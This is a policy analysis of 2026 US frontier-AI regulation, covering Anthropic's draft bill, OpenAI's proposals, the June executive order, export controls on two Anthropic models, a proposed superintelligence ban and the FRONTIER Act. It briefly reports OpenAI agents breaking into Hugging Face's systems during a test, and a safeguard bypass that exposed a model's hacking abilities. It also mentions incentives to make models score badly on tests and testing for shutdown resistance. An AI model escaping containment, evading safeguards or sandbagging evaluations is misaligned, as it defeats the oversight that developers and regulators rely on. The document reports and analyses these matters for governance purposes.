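Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explaining that the company took the draft's casualty and damage figures from California law. In SB 53, the figures define which risks a company has to consider, and a foreseeable and material risk is enough. The draft uses them to set the point at which a court may intervene and also requires the risk to be imminent, which turns a fairly undemanding definition into a very demanding one.

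The draft is far from Anthropic's own practice, which was to apply safeguards when in doubt, as it did when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution. If another developer released an identical model with the same test results but without the safeguards, the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge that more than 50 people were in imminent danger. The department's main evidence would be one small, inconclusive trial, so it would probably lose and the model would stay available.

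Cimino replied to critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the power to urgent court orders against unsafe workplaces and chemicals. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stronger AI laws, called the bar "absurdly high". In a comment reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he reads the draft as saying that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give the department's judgement no deference and would have to weigh the harm to the developer.

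In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Mowshowitz also objected that the thresholds would not have triggered anything in this case, because the attack did far less than a billion dollars of damage. He is right that they would not have triggered a halt to the model, but Cimino says the draft requires developers to tell the government when a model breaks out of containment and gets into outside systems, whatever the damage.

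### OpenAI asks for capability

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, proposes that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and then override state laws on the same risks. If Congress kept those laws' tests, developers' duties would still depend on compute and revenue.

OpenAI also proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI-testing body, evaluate the most capable models before release. The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers "above specified capability thresholds" would also need periodic assessments by outside organisations that CAISI had certified, though OpenAI did not specify any thresholds.

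OpenAI's plan comes closer than Anthropic's to putting a safety-level scheme into law, because crossing a capability threshold would bring a new legal duty. But it depends on measurements that don't yet exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI), two of the four dangers at the centre of the plan. CAISI would develop the measurements later, together with the companies it was measuring. Khan's main worry is that Congress could override the state laws at once, then wait years for the tests meant to replace them.

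OpenAI went further in September, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" before Congress adjourned (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted duties proportionate to capabilities and risks that would apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, but not to start-ups, small developers or researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier".

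Those phrases contain two coverage tests, one based on money and one on ability. Both would cover OpenAI and exempt a student project, but they may conflict for a start-up with a highly capable model and little money. Lehane doesn't say which test should prevail.

OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and its requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By 4 November, Lehane was calling for mechanisms to restrict or shut down dangerous systems (Jolyen, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). The June plan had not included such mechanisms.

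The company's most concrete suggestion for measuring capability came later that month, and it was for an agreement among developers. do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and follows from the loss described earlier:

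perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores, so the limit would be a minimum score. Unlike a compute threshold, it would account for better algorithms, because two models that predict text equally well have the same perplexity even if one took a tenth as much computation.

One weakness of this measure is that scores are comparable only on the same text, and they must be corrected if the models divide it into tokens differently. Another is that reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning without improving its prediction of ordinary text, which is presumably one reason for the "other measurements". Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

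### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have published proposals as specific as Anthropic's for which developers an American law should cover. Google's clearest position is still its 2023 argument in Brussels for testing models' capabilities instead of counting compute. There is little evidence of Microsoft's position beyond the safety policy that Anthropic mentioned and Microsoft's commitment to sign the EU's Code of Practice. A company's own policy is poor evidence of the law it wants, as Anthropic's proposals show.

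Meta, which refused to sign the Code, put $65 million into an AI campaign in the 2026 midterm elections before withdrawing $25 million of it. Mowshowitz describes this as funding to oppose regulation. The funding suggests that Meta wanted fewer rules, but it doesn't show which companies Meta thought any remaining rules should cover.

### A mid-sized developer under each test

A hypothetical developer rents its computers and sells only AI. In its first year it earns $300 million, spends $700 million on R&D and trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. In its second year it earns $400 million, spends $1.2 billion on R&D and trains a model with 2 × 10^26.

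| Test | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's examples of July 2025 | Covered, because of revenue | Covered, because of revenue and spending |
| SB 53, part of the foundation for OpenAI's plan | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Not covered, because the company is too small | All duties, because of spending |
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Depends on thresholds not yet set | Depends on thresholds not yet set |

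The first row assumes that the model also counts as a frontier model on the measures for which Anthropic gave no figures. The October draft would give the same results as the June framework if it kept the same coverage test.

Suppose the first year's model gives novices as much help with planning a biological weapon as Claude Opus 4 did. Anthropic would put ASL-3 safeguards on a model like that. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would require the developer to write and publish its own framework. Neither Anthropic's 2026 proposal nor SB 53 would require anything. If the company sold the model in Europe, the AI Act would presume the model to be in the strictest class, because the Act has no revenue condition.

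In the second year, the developer goes from having no duties under Anthropic's framework to having all of them. If it had kept its R&D spending at $900 million, it would still have been exempt, even with the larger model.

### The charge of self-interest

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observes that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. It argues that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's September list, so a large company could comply easily, while a smaller one would have to build a department to do so. Khan similarly describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's June plan as a "tollbooth" for any start-up trying to enter the top tier.

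The burden of compliance depends on where the threshold lies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 2% of the research budget of a company that has just passed Anthropic's threshold of $1 billion in R&D spending, but 40% of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million and crosses a capability threshold with an unusually good model. The objection is therefore stronger against OpenAI's undefined thresholds than against Anthropic's numbers, which cover Anthropic and exempt nearly all its smaller rivals. Lehane replies that leading laboratories already set their own rules and that public standards would reduce their power, which would be true of standards written without the laboratories' help.

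A more damaging version of the charge is that large developers offer weak federal rules to get rid of stronger state ones. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework. Its October draft made it harder to block a model than the framework did, but still overrode state laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, noted that by Anthropic's own standard the draft should not have overridden any. According to Mother Jones, an Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals. The two clearly differ, however, on the power to block models.

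Both companies also had a commercial interest in avoiding sudden interruptions, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public (The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026)). OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, funds a political group that campaigns against state AI rules with his own money.

However, Anthropic also asked for penalties that rise with a developer's worldwide revenue, which would hurt large companies most, and its draft would let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but still called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September. It said it had not supported some of them before but had reconsidered after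 a jump in capabilities.

Anthropic's caution about blocking powers may also come from experience. The Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit powers that a hostile president could turn against one company. This explains why the draft requires a judge's approval, but it does much less to explain the demand for imminent danger or why states should lose powers the president does not control.

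Cimino justified overriding state laws by saying that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state regulation alone. That reason became weaker in November, when Democrats, who had mostly resisted overriding the states, won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic had already said it would revise this part of the draft, so the next version should show how much of it was a concession to Congress and how much the company wanted for itself.

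## Capability tests in US executive action and in proposed bans, 2026

The three American state laws on frontier models use compute to decide which developers they cover. In June 2026 the Trump administration twice used capability instead. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for government review. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models because it feared what foreign intelligence services might do with them. In September two members of Congress proposed banning any AI system as capable as a human.

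### The order of 2 June

The administration had considered going further. According to reports in early May, certain models might need government clearance before release, a process that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared to the approval of new drugs (National Law Review). Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

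The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out mandatory licensing. It defines the "covered frontier models" it applies to by their "advanced cyber capabilities" rather than by compute or revenue, but it left the threshold for officials to set. They were to build a classified process for measuring these capabilities and choose the level at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has the final say.

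A developer that takes part can

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days; and
- help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order doesn't say what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the tests. The developer doesn't have to add safeguards and may still release the model.

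The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of offensive ability, but officials have not said whether a model must find a software flaw, write code to exploit it or break into a whole network. The tests and the threshold are classified. The other parts of the framework are unclassified, but an official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The White House had not published the framework by 10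 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government already had a more open tester, the Commerce Department's CAISI. Gold reported for CNN that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with it. But according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they carried out the June order.

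### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to government bodies and selected companies on 9 June. The same day it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing its hacking abilities.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive had published an essay a day earlier asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

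The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

- a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security; and
- a regulation that allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

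Both uses were new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it did not clearly have that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

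The letter contained little about capability. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Reuters obtained the letter, which expressed concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards that gave access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code.

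Anthropic disputed how serious this was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The department did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

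On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards on the public model, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using it. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he said that neither model still needed a licence.

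By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI had tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them "extraordinarily strong" (Free Press Journal). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick also attached conditions. Blocking one technique is little evidence that the safeguards would block another, and Anthropic expected people eventually to find a method that defeated them broadly.

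The safeguards had changed in those 18 days, with no known change in the models' underlying abilities. In effect, the department had applied the reasoning behind ASL-3, under which a dangerous ability is acceptable if the safeguards around it are strong enough. But officials were not enforcing a level that Anthropic had written, because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had never set a threshold for cyberattacks.

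### A ban on matching humans

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the term two alternative meanings. It covers

- a system that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks; and
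- a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. Individuals who tried could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and all advanced AI development would pause until that agency had rules in place. The sponsors had not formally introduced the bill by mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

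"Superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability. The word "match" sets a lower standard, closer to what AI companies call artificial general intelligence (AGI). On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president said could qualify as AGI (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). If he was right, the ban might already have covered a model on sale. A 29 September order from the executive branch has since made the term even vaguer. It told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and, for now, gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*.

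The summary does not specify whether a system must match an average adult or an expert, or how many domains make a broad range. Suppose the new agency settled both points by counting a system as superintelligent if it matched the typical professional in 40 of 50 occupations. A developer's latest model does so in 34, and the company plans to train another with four times the compute. It cannot reliably predict from the compute how many more occupations the new model will match, so it has to train the model to find out whether it reaches 40. If it does, its developers have already committed a serious crime.

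So a company could not know from the definition, before training, whether its project was lawful. The definition might work better as a rule for when to stop training. Under the bill, the agency would monitor models throughout their development and could order a developer to test snapshots during training and stop at a score of, say, 37. Anthropic's 2023 policy left a safety margin between tests for the same reason. But the words "easily be modified" would make any margin hard to choose, because a snapshot that scored 37 might reach 41 after cheap fine-tuning of the kind DeepSeek used on other companies' models.

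The second meaning is harder to test, even on a finished model. Evaluators can't let a system try to overthrow a government, but they can test separate skills, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, and then judge whether those skills together would be enough.

The pause has the same problem, since the summary does not define "advanced" development. In March, Sanders had avoided this problem with a draft bill that would have stopped the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Data centres are an input to AI development, and an inspector can see whether someone is building one.

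Sanders and Casar acknowledged drawing on developers' promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology outgrew their safeguards, and says the bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". California's SB 53 had left those promises out. The companies had promised to stop only while their safeguards were inadequate, but the ban has no exception for good safeguards. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" closely follows President Biden's 2023 order, not the developers' promises.

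### Compared with a developer's threshold

| | Precision | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold | Names the ability and the kind of person helped, with numerical limits in one trial | By the developer, on a trained model, often without a clear answer | ASL-3 safeguards, even when in doubt |
| June executive order | A threshold that the public cannot see | By the government, on models that developers submit | Up to 30 days' government access |
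| Commerce Department's letter | Names two models but no level of ability | By the government, with unpublished results | A licence for every foreign user |
| Proposed ban | Human performance across an undefined range | No agreed test | Destruction of the system, and prison |

Heim and Koessler's rule was that crude measures should have light, reversible consequences. The executive order follows this rule, because its threshold may well be imperfect but a mistake sets a developer back only a few weeks. The ban breaks it by combining the vaguest test in the table with the harshest penalties. The letter falls between the two, because Lutnick could and did reverse it, but it took a product away from everyone who used it.

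### Why officials could use capability

By 2026 the government had people who could test models, which regulators had largely lacked two years earlier. Having these testers made the June order workable, but it doesn't explain why statutes still rely on compute, because a legislature could have given the same testers a legal role.

Voluntary participation explains more. Statutes favour compute because developers need to know in advance whether they are covered, and a voluntary scheme removes that need. Under the June order, a developer in doubt can ask, and one that never asks has broken no rule. Officials could therefore leave the definition to a later, secret process, which would be very hard to defend in a law that imposed fines. The White House accord that six AI companies signed on 29 September needs no coverage test at all, since it applies to whoever signed it. According to Reuters'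 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

The Commerce Department could not rely on voluntary cooperation in June, but it had an existing power to write to a single company. Its letter named two models already on the market. Secretary Lutnick had to decide only about these two, whereas legislators have to describe in advance every dangerous model that any company might build.

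The two approaches also support each other, since a developer can refuse a review but, after June, has good reason not to. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form". At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the models of companies that did not follow the order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026). OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

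### The objection that nobody can predict it

Six days after the letter to Anthropic, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested those models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Other developers needed those answers to judge whether their own models might be restricted too.

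Anthropic's experience supports the complaint. The company worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but did not learn from this where the limit was. It lost the use of both models three days after the launch.

Kessler replied that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His view has some merit, because a published statute would have needed to anticipate the bypass, whereas the department could act within days of hearing about it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that without broader safety rules, one-off private orders may be the only tool the department has. Keeping test questions secret also helps, because a developer can't train a model to fail questions it has never seen.

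Officials could keep the tests classified without keeping their reasons secret. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a general control once it knows which technical features worry it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the June order, the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. The paper proposes that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners, and that federally funded research centres with security clearance, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments.

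The objection is weaker against the order than against the letter, because a developer that takes part in the review can at least ask about its model before release. Export controls give developers no such chance. Anthropic had asked for a power to block models under a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that July, would write emergency powers of this kind into law.

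## The FRONTIER Act, 2026: three tiers set by compute, revenue and spending

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. The bill would sort the developers of the largest AI models into three tiers. Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, much as Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards built on ASL-2. But developers would move up a tier as their revenue and spending grow, regardless of what their models can do.

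Two federal proposals from 2025 differed from the FRONTIER Act. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a single tier, which would require anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations to put it through a Department of Energy testing programme. Dean Ball, who had co-written the paper on regulating companies by their spending, published a draft statute that was closer to developers' own schemes. He defined a safety framework by its capability thresholds and by the mitigations a developer would add in stages as its models reached them, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires thresholds but does not require mitigations to be added in stages.

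### The three tiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months together with those of its affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new or substantially changed model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
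| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

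A developer has to meet both figures to enter a higher tier, and for most companies the spending figure will determine their tier. The revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in California's SB 53. Revenue can come from any source, but the spending must be on AI development. California would treat the $50-billion carmaker imagined earlier as a large frontier developer, but the carmaker would have only the basic duties under this bill if it had spent $300 million on AI in three years. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

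The fines are higher than California's and apply in every tier. A developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

In the middle tier, an outside auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The audit requirement closely follows the one in Illinois's law, down to the condition that auditors have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". In the top tier, an independent verification organisation also judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The organisation is a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months.

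"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a man-made epidemic, and there is no accepted way to do that. The bill leaves the method to the verifiers, who must propose their own benchmarks when they apply for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different verdicts on equally dangerous models.

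### Three companies with the same model

Suppose three companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. All three models help novices plan a biological weapon as much as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's trial, where it raised their scores by a factor of 2.53.

| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research laboratory with no real product | $20 million | $12 billion | Lowest | Basic |
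| Growing company | $400 million | $3 billion | Middle | Basic |
| Established company | $40 billion | $50 billion | Highest | Heavier |

The established company needs a framework. If it has set its limit at an uplift of 2.8 times, its verifier can object that the limit is too high, or that a small trial can't show whether a model is below it. None of the three state laws gives an outsider the job of checking for such problems.

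The growing company also needs a framework, and it too may choose 2.8. Its auditor can confirm that it ran the trial and reported the result honestly, but has no authority to decide whether 2.8 was a sensible number.

The laboratory isn't required to have a framework. When it releases the model, it must publish a report covering any risk assessments made under its framework, but without a framework it may have none to include. If it keeps the model in-house, it doesn't have to publish a report. It would still have to report serious incidents.

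Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and argues that its tiers match scrutiny to risk. But in this example, the same risk gets different scrutiny. A company's size is a reasonable guide to how many people use its models and how soon it is likely to build something new, but a poor guide to what a given model can do.

King himself objects to the laboratory's position. He points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything, and wants a company to count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. That would fix the problem but create a smaller one, because a retailer with more than $5 billion in sales would enter the top tier by training a single large model. Dropping only the revenue condition would avoid both problems.

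### Where capability comes in

The bill's three tiers are set by compute, revenue and spending, not by what a system can do, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that obligations would depend on a system's abilities. A model's abilities matter mainly in the thresholds a large developer writes for itself and in the Secretary of Commerce's power to stop a model.

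**Thresholds in the framework.** A large developer must explain how it

- identifies the thresholds it uses to tell whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- assesses its models against them;
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally; and
- has a third party assess the chance that a model will exceed them.

This is close to California's wording and has the same gap: a developer need not state in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. California's experience suggests that the gap matters. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in cursory, general terms, and the state has no realistic way to get more detail from the company. The federal bill could remedy this, because it would require the Under Secretary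 to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. These could include measurable thresholds and perhaps a planned response to each.

The bill also widens what a framework should cover. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses California's casualty and damage figures but also includes help with making a "cyber weapon" if that help is not publicly available. A large developer would therefore have to consider whether its model could help human hackers, a risk California left out of its 2025 definition.

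**Emergency orders.** The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers all three tiers, so it applies to the laboratory in the example. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing at which the Secretary must justify it. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to ten years in prison.

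The Secretary can make an order conditional on safeguards. For example, an order could forbid a developer to offer a model without classifiers that block questions about weapons. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met its conditions. This resembles ASL-3, under which Anthropic could release a worrying model if the model was protected well enough. But Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards beforehand, while the Secretary would choose them in an emergency.

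The bill is less clear about how dangerous a model must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of the harm. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster doesn't have to be close. On that reading, an unprotected copy of Claude Opus 4 might qualify if officials thought its trial results showed a material risk of more than 50 deaths. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require much more, as Anthropic's own draft bill would.

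Heim and Koessler's rule was that crude measures should trigger only light duties, and the bill mostly follows it. Compute, revenue and spending trigger paperwork and inspections, but a model can be stopped only on evidence about the model and its use.

The orders also cover some models below the compute threshold. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order against one model extends to later models trained substantially on its outputs, however little compute they took, so a developer couldn't avoid an order by distilling the forbidden model into a small one. But the original model must have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a dangerous model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for V3, the Secretary could not use this power. Officials would have to use export controls or similar measures, which the bill stops them from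 using against larger models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The thresholds are supposed to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Meeting that goal could easily require lowering a threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise them.

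At the rate of algorithmic progress used earlier for SB 1047, a developer in 2028 could match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the older model could help someone make a weapon, the newer one probably could too, but its developer would have no duties under the bill.

Falling prices have a similar effect on the spending figures. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in three years, $800 million of it on computing, is in the middle tier if it has the revenue. Once the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles again, the same work would cost $800 million in total, and the developer would drop to the lowest tier even though its models were just as capable. This would happen to companies behind the leaders, since the leaders tend to spend their savings on larger training runs.

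A threshold that can only rise suits a law about models nobody yet understands, but this bill's stated aim is to cover whatever presents catastrophic risk. There is a case for raising the figures, since Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that dozens of models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, many of them far from the newest. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives no reason for ruling out decreases. The most likely reason is to reassure small developers that no official could bring them under the law by lowering the figures.

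King wants officials to be able to raise or lower the compute threshold. He would prefer to go further and count a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department designates as showing a potential for catastrophic risk. This would restore a capability test to the coverage rule, as in the first drafts of SB 1047. King's version is clearer than those drafts because the department would name the benchmarks, so developers wouldn't have to guess which ones were "common". But as under those drafts, a developer would find out whether the law covered its model only after training it, and would have a reason to make it score badly.

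### From the June draft to the July bill

On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a first version, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It also dealt with cybersecurity, jobs, schools and research, and they later divided it into separate bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that its rules on frontier models borrowed heavily from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock describes some of the transparency provisions as "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

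| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-size test | Revenue above $500 million a year | Two steps, each combining revenue and AI spending over 36 months |
| Licensed outside review | Every large developer | Only very large developers |
| Main regulator | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| State laws it would override | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
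| Duration of the override | Three years | No expiry date |

In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected the June figure of $500 million to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The figure matches SB 53's, so developers' practice influenced Congress indirectly, through California's text, as it had influenced New York and Illinois. The July bill has no findings, so it doesn't repeat California's acknowledgement that the largest developers were already publishing frameworks.

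King traces the idea of licensed verifiers to a different source, an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under that proposal, the government would set goals for AI safety and license private regulators to compete to achieve them. King doesn't claim that the bill's drafters took the idea from this proposal. If they did, someone at a developer influenced the bill through research, as happened with the compute threshold, and not through the company's safety levels.

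Competition between verifiers could make them more competent or more lenient. King expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. Bullock had warned that under Illinois's law, auditors may compete to be the least trouble to the companies that pay them. Federal licensing addresses this concern for the top tier, where the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete or it approved a model that proved unacceptably risky. It does much less for the middle tier, whose auditors need no licence.

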